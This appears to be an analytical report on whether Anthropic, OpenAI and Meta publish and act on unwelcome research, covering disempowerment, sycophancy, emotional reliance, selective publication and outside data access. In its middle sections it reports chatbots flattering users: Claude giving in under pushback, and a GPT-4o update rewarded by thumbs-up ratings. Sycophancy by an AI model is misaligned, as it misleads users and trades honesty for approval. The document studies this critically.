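Meta is the only company where outsiders can compare what researchers found with what the company chose to publish. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the five projects would have shown, and some might have produced good news. The evidence in every case exists because someone left, leaked information or sued. A company with more loyal staff or fewer lawsuits could therefore look much better while withholding just as much.

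### Anthropic's unfavourable findings

Anthropic's report on the spam network its filters had missed was only mildly embarrassing, and it advertised the tool that found the network. Two papers from January 2026 are more awkward for the company.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might be weakening people's control over their own lives. They had Claude rate whether conversations could leave someone with false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or plans that went against their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they could not see what happened to people afterwards.

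About 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for false beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and rose over time. Some people later regretted acting on Claude's advice, and Saunders quotes one who told it, "You made me do stupid things."

These rates are low, but Claude has many users. If people held 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 7,700 conversations daily. The most troubling result for the business is that users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others. A company that trained its chatbot to please people could therefore make the problem worse while its satisfaction scores improved.

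In the other paper, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most of them junior. Everyone had to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know, and half could use an AI assistant. They then took a quiz on what they had learned. The group with AI averaged 50%, and the group without it 67%. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

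Anthropic has little to gain from a finding like this, because it sells coding tools and an employer who read the paper might reasonably keep them away from new recruits. Publishing it is therefore fairly good evidence of publication independence. However, the experiment was small and covered only people's first hours with one library. One result was also somewhat reassuring for the company: participants who asked the AI to explain things learned more than those who let it write the code for them.

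Later in 2026, Anthropic released the Stanford group's finding that people often give Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. But Saunders points out that the results of an internal survey of Anthropic's employees became public in April only because someone leaked them. He still concludes that Anthropic publishes more uncomfortable findings than OpenAI does, and that this candour is part of its brand. Both judgements seem right on the available evidence.

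Members of the societal-impacts team told Field that Anthropic's leaders had never blocked their research. They have no obvious reason to lie, and they know far more about this than outsiders do. But their work needs the company's approval, so its leaders could start blocking it in the future. Their statement also covers only studies that people proposed and finished. They made it in 2025, before the company filed to sell shares and moved the team into the Anthropic Institute.

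According to Tiku, Jack Clark, who runs the Institute, said in May 2026 that its work helps to "produce better data for the world", including when the results reflect badly on AI. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group that Anthropic supports, trusts the industry less. He told Tiku that former academics now working in technology had sent him policy papers that their employers would not let them publish. Carson declined to name the firms, so his account is not evidence against Anthropic in particular, but it suggests that firms quietly block papers more often than they end up in public disputes over them.

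### What readers can infer from silence

Anthropic has published some unfavourable results, but readers can't tell from these how many it withheld. Suppose one company obtains three unfavourable results and publishes them all, while another obtains ten and publishes three. A reader who counts the published results will consider the companies equally candid.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of what to publish matters. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot causes a certain harm, and the company can run a study to test for it. If the harm exists, the study reports it 80% of the time. If there is no harm, the study wrongly reports some 10% of the time and gives a favourable result the other 90%.

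Imagine 1,000 chatbots, of which 500 cause the harm and 500 do not. If each company runs one study and publishes it whatever the result, the reader can work out what a favourable study means as follows:

1. Of the 500 harmful chatbots, 20% get a favourable study, which is 100.
2. Of the 500 harmless ones, 90% get a favourable study, which is 450.
3. Favourable studies therefore number 550, and 100 of them concern harmful chatbots. The chance of harm is 100 ÷ 550, or about 18%.

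One honest study has reduced the reader's estimate from 50% to 18%.

Now suppose that each company runs five independent studies and shows the public one favourable study if it has any. The reader sees the same paper as before, but it means something different:

1. A harmful chatbot fails to get a favourable study only if all five report harm. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. The other 67% of companies have something favourable to show, which is about 336 of the 500.
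2. For a harmless chatbot, the chance that all five studies wrongly report harm is 0.1 multiplied by itself five times, or 1 in 100,000. Practically all 500 companies have a favourable study to show.
3. The chance of harm is now 336 ÷ 836, or about 40%.

The published study has lost most of its value as evidence, because a company that runs enough studies can usually find a favourable one. This is true even though nobody has falsified anything and the study may be excellent. The 40% figure depends on the five studies being independent. If they all shared the same data and flaws, they would tend to agree, and the correct figure would be between 18% and 40%.

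In the third case, the reader knows that a company has completed one study, but no paper appears. Suppose companies publish 30% of unfavourable results and 90% of favourable ones.

1. Of the 500 harmful chatbots, 400 get an unfavourable result, and companies withhold 70% of those, or 280. Another 100 get a favourable result, and companies withhold 10% of those, or 10. That makes 290 silent companies.
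2. Of the 500 harmless chatbots, 50 get an unfavourable result, of which companies withhold 35. The other 450 get a favourable result, of which companies withhold 45. That makes 80 silent companies.
3. Altogether 370 companies are silent, and 290 of them have harmful chatbots. The chance of harm is 290 ÷ 370, or about 78%.

The company's silence raises the reader's estimate from 50% to 78% only because the company withholds bad results more often than good ones. If it withheld 10% of both, 50 harmful and 50 harmless chatbots would go unreported, and the estimate would stay at 50%.

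The reader also has to know that the study produced a result. Companies abandon many studies because someone leaves or the money runs out. If half of all known studies ended for such reasons before producing a result, the chance of harm when a company publishes nothing would be about 58%. The allegation about OpenAI's five projects is hard to interpret because some of them may have ended before finding anything.

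Readers don't know that most company studies exist, so they can't infer anything when a company doesn't publish one. Study registration would make the existence of these studies public. Without it, the public learned of Project Mercury five years later, and only because school districts had sued.

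## Whether findings change the product

A company can publish an unwelcome finding without changing its product. In December 2025, according to Field, most of Anthropic's societal-impacts team wanted the company to make more use of their work to improve both its models and products such as the Claude chatbot and Claude Code.

### What counts as influence

A finding influences a product if the company would have made a different decision about the product without it. Companies usually claim something vaguer. On the team's web page, Anthropic writes that it integrates the team's findings into "changes to Claude's behavior, new evaluations, and product improvements". That may well be true, but Anthropic doesn't name a specific decision there. Managers can also cite a study to support a decision they had already made, and the company can then say the study "informed" the product even though it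 didn't change it.

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed shows how hard it can be to tell whether research or commercial interest drove a product change. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour posts that got friends and family to interact. He said research had shown passive viewing to be worse for people's wellbeing, and he presented the change as a sacrifice because he expected people to spend less time on the site.

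Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in a Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, that internal documents showed another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new formula gave a post one point for a like and 30 for a significant comment. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Zuckerberg may have believed the research on wellbeing, but the company also had a commercial reason to do much the same thing, so the research may have made no difference.

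To show that a finding influenced a product, we need to identify a specific change, show that the finding came before the decision to make it, and have some reason to think the company would not have made it anyway. The best such reason is that the change reduces revenue. If a company makes such a change after a study, without pressure from a lawsuit or scandal, the study probably mattered. A change that also makes money may help users just as much, but it is weaker evidence that the company listened to the researchers.

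Whether the change then worked is a separate matter. A finding can alter a decision that turns out to achieve nothing.

### Changes that also served the business

Anthropic's clearest case of acting on its findings came from the first study using Anthropic Insights, then called Clio. Tamkin and colleagues found a group of accounts using one elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, several others reselling access to Claude without permission, and a spam network. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases.

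The researchers also looked for weaknesses in the company's safety filters by having Claude separately rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. The filters had flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group, which was about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

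Field reported that Anthropic responded by stepping up its detection of coordinated misuse in individual conversations and by working out how to monitor for problems it had not yet identified. Miles McCain said the company made Clio an "important part of our safety monitoring stack" after the team published the paper.

This probably passes the test for influence. Several of the schemes would have evaded simpler tools that look for matching text, so the existing safeguards would probably have kept missing them. But Anthropic also had good business reasons to act. Resellers take customers, and automated accounts on the free version use computing power that nobody pays for. Neither Field nor the paper gives a figure for how much more abuse the company caught afterwards.

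Another case has better measurements. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a sample of 1 million conversations from March and April, including about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in Claude's replies in 9% of these 38,000 conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was higher for spirituality, at 38%, but relationships produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, so the company decided to work on Claude's replies about relationships.

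The researchers also found out when Claude was most likely to give in. It was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which people pushed back against it, and in 9% of the rest. Anthropic used this to change the training of two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview:

1. Staff identified the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail.
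2. They built artificial conversations about relationships that followed these patterns.
3. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each one, and another copy of Claude graded them against the document that describes how Claude should behave.
4. To test the new models, staff took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and which users had shared through the feedback button. The new models then had to continue them.

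In relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It also improved on other subjects.

This is the most specific public account of the team's research leading to a change in Claude's training. It does not show that the research caused all of the improvement, because many things change between models. Anthropic acknowledges this and says sycophancy had already been declining in earlier generations. Most likely the finding determined where Anthropic directed its effort, and some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

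The published figures come from conversations in March and April 2026, but both new models already existed by 30 April. Either Anthropic finished training within weeks of the finding, or the researchers had already seen the pattern in earlier data that they did not publish.

It's also unclear whether the change helped or hurt the business. People tend to like flattery in the moment, so reducing it could reduce use. But too much flattery can drive customers away, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

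That month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Four employees told The New York Times that users in trials preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the new version felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April. Users immediately complained that it praised everything, including one person's mock proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

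OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made the wrong decision. It explained that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of its pre-release checks.

Accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI said its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told The New York Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. On either account, the company had a warning before the release and acted only when its customers were angry. It then went back to the March version to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding, although Sam Altman came to regard that version as too sycophantic as well.

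### Changes that cost engagement or revenue

After OpenAI's 2025 studies with MIT linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness, the company's safety researchers proposed a reminder to take a break, meant to make people use the product less, at least for an hour or two. The studies included a survey, a month-long trial and an analysis of roughly 3 million voice conversations from 6,000 heavy users, according to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*.

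OpenAI did not act on the proposal at first. The New York Times reported that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports that ChatGPT had severely affected some users.

Fairly weak evidence should have been enough to try a reminder, since one takes little work to build and is easy to remove, though the colleagues may have had a point. A company applies two standards of evidence if it demands strong proof of harm before making a small change but releases an update because a small group of users liked it.

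OpenAI made larger changes later in 2025. In August it made GPT-5 the standard model, and OpenAI reported that poor responses in mental health emergencies were more than 25% less common than with GPT-4o. In October it updated GPT-5 with the help of more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three measurements of how the model responds to people who are becoming emotionally reliant on it:

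| Measurement | Compared with | Fall in unwanted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% |
| OpenAI's estimate for real use | GPT-5 in August | About 80% |
| Automated test of difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 94% |

The last figure is calculated from OpenAI's report that the share of acceptable responses rose from 50% to 97%, which means the unacceptable share fell from 50% to 3%. The three rows use different conversations and different starting points, so some difference between them is expected. Still, human experts saw the smallest improvement, even though they were comparing the new model with the oldest one. The clinicians also disagreed with one another in roughly a quarter of cases. ChatGPT seems to have improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Two outside groups, the MIT laboratory and Stanford psychiatrists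 working with Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better at handling mental health problems, according to The New York Times.

The safer model seems to have been less popular. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Four employees told the newspaper that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new version was not connecting with users. An attached memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that customers could soon choose a friendlier personality.

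OpenAI therefore accepted some loss of engagement, at least for a while. It is hard to say how much the research contributed to this, because by then the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his own life, had sued the company, and reporters were collecting similar cases. The research's influence is clearer in OpenAI's safety tests. In October the company added emotional reliance to the standard tests for every new model, and it says that its definition of the problem builds on its earlier work in the area.

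OpenAI made a further change in May 2026 that had no obvious downside. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs of suicide or violence from one conversation to the next. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. The company gives no starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. OpenAI credits mental health experts for their advice, but names no study that led to the change. One of the Stanford psychiatrists had pointed out in autumn 2025 that GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

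Meta's records are more revealing because they show the company accepting a finding in one place but refusing to apply it more widely. After the 2018 overhaul, Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They traced part of the problem to one element of the formula, which promoted a post if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

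Early tests showed that reducing this element for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The researchers' influence is unusually easy to trace because they identified the cause, proposed the remedy and tested it. But the start of the pandemic gave Facebook another reason to reduce false health information, which may have made the decision easier.

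In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to subjects other than health, where the finding was just as good and perhaps more useful. Afterwards she wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", was the engagement measure by which Facebook judged its own success. Nearly a year and a half later, after the riot at the US Capitol and a series of user surveys, Facebook announced wider tests of a similar change for political posts.

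Another proposal, to hide the number of likes on posts, took six years and a lawsuit. Meta tested the change in January 2020 in an experiment called Project Daisy. Earlier research had suggested that getting fewer likes was associated with worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. According to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, state attorneys general later presented evidence that Meta had estimated the change would reduce its advertising revenue by 1% and had then declined to make it the default. Meta has long maintained that the results were inconclusive.

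If the evidence was too weak to act on, refusing to give up 1% of revenue was an ordinary business judgement. But Meta, which stood to lose the money, also decided whether the evidence was good enough. In August 2026 it agreed to hide likes from teenagers by default, as part of a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion. Meta already had the finding, but ignoring it had become more expensive. Meta (2026) described the agreement as building on its "longstanding efforts" to support teenagers.

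### Findings with little or no visible result

When Sharma and colleagues reported that Claude sometimes risked weakening people's judgement, Anthropic announced no change to the product. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic suggested two responses but set no date for either and named nobody responsible. The company could study users over time, because its safeguards mostly check one exchange at a time and may miss a pattern that builds up slowly. It could also teach people to notice when they are handing their decisions to an AI.

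The new training on relationship advice, three months later, may have been a partial response to the January paper. Relationships were among the subjects with the highest rates of risk in that paper, and McCain worked on both studies. But Anthropic did not present the training as a response to the paper, and the paper covered more than flattery, including cases in which Claude wrote complete messages for people to send to a partner or relative. Anthropic wrote that reducing sycophancy was "necessary but not sufficient".

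Users in the paper generally rated risky conversations highly, but ratings fell below average where there were signs that people had acted on distorted values or on plans that were not really their own. Ratings stayed high where people had come to believe something false and seemed to have acted on it. A product team that relied on ratings would find no reason to help these users.

Sometimes a company changes the product so slightly that almost nobody is affected. Instagram introduced a prompt to take a break after long scrolling, but teenagers had to switch it on themselves. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's teen wellbeing team from 2022 to 2023, testified that 0.165% of them did so. Platformer reported that when he raised the low figure, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect the company against upcoming lawsuits.

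Internal documents shown in court put the adoption of Instagram's Take a Break tool at 1.8%, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, replied that the company later turned its safety features on by default in accounts for teenagers. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta complained more generally that the lawyers suing it had quoted its documents selectively. That may be so, but at the reported rate few people used the tool, and someone counting new safety features would still have recorded it as a success.

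### Working closely with product teams

Researchers who work near the product have more chances to change it. McCain told Field that his team sat a couple of rows of desks away from Anthropic's trust and safety staff and could send them concerns on Slack. News of a spam network would probably reach those staff quickly. When Ganguli was recruiting, he promised candidates that they would work with engineers, designers and product managers.

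Closeness also gives researchers a stake in the product. Suppose a company judges two teams by how many of their recommendations it adopts. One team makes ten cheap recommendations, and the company accepts nine. The other makes five cheap recommendations and five expensive ones, and the company accepts only the cheap ones. The first team looks almost twice as influential, so the second will learn to stop proposing anything expensive, even if nobody tells its members to protect revenue.

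When the same people find a fault, help to fix it and then measure the result, they naturally want the fix to have worked. The work on relationship advice had this weakness because one group reported the original problem, the new training and the improvement, and relied on Claude to grade the replies. The researchers did check a small number of the grades by hand, using conversations that people had agreed to share. Having someone who had no part in the training run the final test would be better still.

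Distance also has a drawback, because managers can ignore people they don't work with. OpenAI's council of eight outside experts on wellbeing reportedly warned unanimously that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, but the company pressed on with the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

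OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan for an erotic ChatGPT in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that by then engineers were struggling to keep illegal scenarios out of the model's output, and the age-estimation system was misjudging one user in ten. Some employees doubted that the feature suited the company's mission, and some investors saw "relatively small upside" in it. The advisers had wanted this outcome, but their objections may have had little to do with it.

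Working close to the product does not guarantee that findings will change it either. Volichenko worked inside Instagram on the problem he was studying and still could not get effective features released. Neither he nor OpenAI's researchers had a rule requiring anyone to respond to the evidence.

OpenAI created something like this rule after the GPT-4o episode, when it promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, even if users in trials liked the model. It also added emotional reliance to its standard tests. Once a finding becomes a test that every model must take, the researchers no longer have to persuade the product team each time, and they can risk being less popular. But this only works if a bad score can stop a release. In May 2025 OpenAI said it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and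 had not used them to block a launch directly.

### A log of findings and decisions

Much of the uncertainty in these cases comes from missing records, many of which companies probably already have. Stepanov's memo, which became public only because it leaked, set out what her team had proposed, who had turned it down and why.

For every completed study, a public log could record the date of the finding, what the researchers recommended, who made the decision and why, the expected effect on revenue or use, and any later measurements. It would have to include the recommendations that managers refused, because readers would learn little more from a list of successes than from the statement that research "informs" the product.

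The log would also need to record what the company would have done without the study. One fairly easy way to do this is for product managers to write down their plans before they see the results. If Anthropic's managers ordered new training on relationship advice after seeing the figure of 25%, readers could tell whether the finding had changed the decision by checking whether the training was already planned.

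To show that a change worked, the company could train two versions of a model that differ only in the new data and give both the same test. This might cost too much for a large model, but comparing versions of a smaller model, or repeating only the last stage of training, would still be informative.

Managers who knew that outsiders would read the log might write more respectable reasons than their real ones, so somebody independent would need to compare a sample of entries with internal messages. Companies would also have to delay publishing some details, such as how they detect spam accounts, to avoid helping spammers. Under Meta's settlement, an independent auditor will report to the states every year for five years. The auditor will check only whether Meta has kept to the agreed terms, so the reports should show whether teenagers can still see likes by default but won't show which of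 its researchers' other proposals Meta has turned down.

Even a short entry in spring 2025 could have made a difference at OpenAI. It would have recorded that researchers had suggested reminders to take a break, and that the company had not acted because some staff considered the study too small. Readers could then have asked when OpenAI would run a larger one.

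## Outside researchers working with company data and money

Outside researchers who study an AI company usually depend on it for data, and sometimes for money. Facebook, now Meta, has the longest record of such arrangements because it began sharing data with academics well before chatbots became popular. Anthropic tried a similar arrangement in 2026, when three outside groups designed studies of Claude conversations.

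### Facebook's faulty data

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg promoted a plan to give academics data for research on misinformation, showing how Facebook's users responded to posts and links. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that researchers who joined the programme, Social Science One, waited almost two years for the data. The dataset the researchers eventually received contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links that people had shared between January 2017 and July 2019, according to King and Persily's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*.

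Academics used the data for about two years before they learned that the US figures covered only about half of Facebook's users, The New York Times reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Facebook had left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect. People who ignore politics online probably read different things from people who follow political pages, so the omission could have affected almost any finding about news.

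In *Addendum to: Research note*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated one of their own studies with the corrected data. Fake news made up 10% of clicks in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data, so the mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was.

A known feature of the dataset distorted the results more. It left out any link with fewer than 100 public shares. People are more likely to publicly share a fake story they have seen than an ordinary link, so the cutoff made fake news look more common than it was. In a representative sample of web use from the research firm Nielsen, fake news made up only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook. Both problems made the company look worse, so errors in company data don't always favor the company. Outsiders often can't tell which way the data are biased until they can compare them with another source.

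### The 2020 election studies

Meta's next large collaboration gave outside researchers more power. Meta's researchers started it by approaching two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Stroud and Tucker then selected 15 more academics, as Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

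The team for the Meta 2020 US election project came from scholars already connected with Social Science One. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, said in an interview that this was efficient but that "you could argue" Meta had already vetted these people (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). Still, some of them were longtime critics of the company.

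Meta paid for the research, but the academics took none of its money. Tucker told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this "was crucial to our independence". The academics also had their own publicity team, which refused to meet Meta's. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results of the first four papers until a few weeks before publication.

Michael Wagner watched more than 500 hours of meetings over three years. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not want other companies and universities to copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". The academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the final wording, but Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. Meta also would not let the academics test new features of their own. They could pay people to leave Facebook or show them posts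 in chronological order, but they could not find out whether a differently designed Facebook would have made people less hostile to their opponents.

Only Meta's employees handled the raw data. The academics checked code and watched analyses over a shared screen, so they relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything more. Meta refused to give one team data on who follows whom. After the journal *Science* accepted the team's paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have such data, and a Meta researcher replied that some had been available. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

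Meta's staff also influenced which papers were published first. They recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. The first headlines therefore suggested that Facebook had done little harm. But experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order, so the choice does not prove that Meta was managing the news.

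The academics have a good defence. They could not have run these experiments without Meta, and they had the final say in disagreements about methods. Several of them, as well as Wagner, told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied almost all the data they asked for and had not tried to influence the research. But Meta overstated the academics' independence in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), where it said they had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". A company that can refuse requests for data has some control over the research, even if it rarely refuses.

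The academics also controlled only their own papers, not how Meta described the findings. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, cited the first four papers as more evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Stroud and Tucker did persuade Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers appeared.

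The project was still producing papers in July 2026. The latest describes an experiment with nearly 16,000 volunteers. For three months, researchers filtered the feeds of half the volunteers to remove posts by sources that repeatedly spread falsehoods. They found no change in any of ten outcomes, including polarisation and belief in false claims. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, praised the study in the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) but warned that technology companies might use it to excuse themselves. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it spreading falsehoods at least twice, so the experiment provides little evidence about falsehoods they missed.

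Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics had the final say over the text. The paper also came out too late to test Meta's current policy. Meta had ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so it could no longer remove posts there the way the researchers had tested.

### The 63 emergency measures

During the 2020 experiments, Meta changed the product that the academics were studying. One experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December and compared Facebook's ordinary algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The ordinary feed contained 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed. But from around the start of November, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures, some of which pushed down unreliable news about the election.

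Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% while the emergency measures were in place. They argued that the measures might therefore account for a considerable part of the 40.9%, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm was good at limiting misinformation.

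A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the ordinary feed about 59. If the measures had cut the number in the ordinary feed by 24% throughout the experiment and left the other feed alone, the ordinary feed would have contained about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), and the difference between the feeds would have been 22%, not 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the measures started almost halfway through, and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. On these figures the ordinary feed would still have contained fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been smaller than the published one.

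The original team replied that it had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and had acknowledged in the paper that a different algorithm might have given different results. It stood by its overall conclusions.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues overstate the secrecy of the 63 measures when they call them secret. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Michael Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly said it was changing the algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed the change widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming. But as Bagchi and colleagues point out, the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the measures.

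Meta had a good reason to limit false claims about an election during the vote count, and nothing suggests that it did so to improve the study's results. A simple remedy would have been to give the academics a dated list of every change to the feed. An AI company could do the same for outside studies of its chatbot, since a new model or revised instructions could alter the results halfway through.

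Bagchi and colleagues found the problem using the dataset of shared links that Facebook had created for Social Science One. Meta did not pay for their work or review it. The dataset had serious faults, but because people outside the company could use it, they could check a study that Meta had helped to write. Facebook has not updated the dataset since 2022.

### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

Anthropic (2026) believes its pilot was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. OpenAI's earlier work with MIT was a joint project, so the claim may well be right. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team ran the pilot in seven steps:

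1. In February 2026 it began working with three partners: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. They had expertise that Anthropic's team lacked. Anthropic also already knew them and trusted them to cope with a rough first attempt.
2. Each group chose its research topic and wrote the questions that Claude would answer about every conversation. Anthropic's researchers helped to put these into a form the tool could use, and assessed the proposals for legal risk.
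3. Anthropic tried the questions on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, and the groups made their last changes. Its legal and privacy staff then reviewed the final versions.
4. Anthropic ran the tool on about 250,000 conversations for each group, all from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats. METR studied sessions with Claude Code from before and after the release of a new model, using only customers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic left out business and API customers.
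5. Its staff read every cluster that the tool had described, and redacted or removed some. The Societal Impacts team had the final say on what to share, and nobody outside Anthropic saw a conversation.
6. The partners had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a draft. It could ask for changes on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. It requested some corrections to descriptions of how the tool works.
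7. Anthropic published the same data that it had given to the partners.

The company paid for all the runs. It also gave the data to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had $1,000 in Claude credits and spent two weeks trying to identify users. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

This result is encouraging because privacy is one of the main reasons companies give for not sharing data. Anthropic's written privacy rules also classify an unflattering pattern as a research result, not a privacy harm. Their example is a finding that many users want advice on how to cheat on their partners. Having this rule in writing would make it harder for Anthropic to use privacy as an excuse for hiding bad news.

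The table gives the share of material that Anthropic redacted or removed.

| Group | Subject | Clusters affected | Conversations affected | Full write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% | November 2026 |
| Oxford | Users' feelings and Claude's behaviour | 3.33%, plus one whole question | 3.85% | Unfinished in early December |
| METR | Time saved by coding agents | 1.8% | 2.96% | Unfinished in early December |

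Anthropic says it told the partners why it had changed or removed each cluster. It shared most clusters that described misuse and held back those that described how people got around its safeguards. Yet *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford group's paper (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), says that Anthropic removed the conversations that did not comply with its usage policies. If that were correct, the data would understate how often people misuse Claude.

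The paper's wording is probably loose, since the amount is below 5% in both accounts. But after working with the data for months, these researchers still described the missing data differently than the company that had removed it did.

### What the outside groups found

About 37% of all conversations in the pilot involved consequential work (the kind that affects others or is hard to undo), not over half, as its best-known result states. Shao and colleagues excluded the 34% of conversations that contained no task to assess, then put 56% of the rest in their top two categories (0.56 × 0.66 ≈ 0.37). They also found Claude teaching the user something in 67% of the conversations they assessed for this, or about 47% of the whole sample.

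People directed the work themselves in 72% of conversations. About half contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. Shao and colleagues traced 39% of these cases mainly to Claude, 19% to the user and 42% to both. The friction often helped people work out what they wanted or learn why a program had failed.

People substantially reworked Claude's output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks, but in only 52% of those in the highest category, where mistakes could have severe consequences. Shao and colleagues warn that this might weaken human oversight where it matters most. Anthropic left this finding out of its August summary, though the researchers may not have finished that part of the analysis by then.

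All these figures depend on Claude's judgement. For each question, the Stanford group compared its own labels with Claude's on only ten WildChat conversations. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until agreement on those ten reached 100%. This is a reasonable way to find bad wording, but agreement may be much lower on conversations the questions weren't adjusted to fit. The researchers then tried the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but only to check whether the answers varied enough to be informative.

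In Oxford's early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These are only associations, and a cheerful user might also make Claude warmer.

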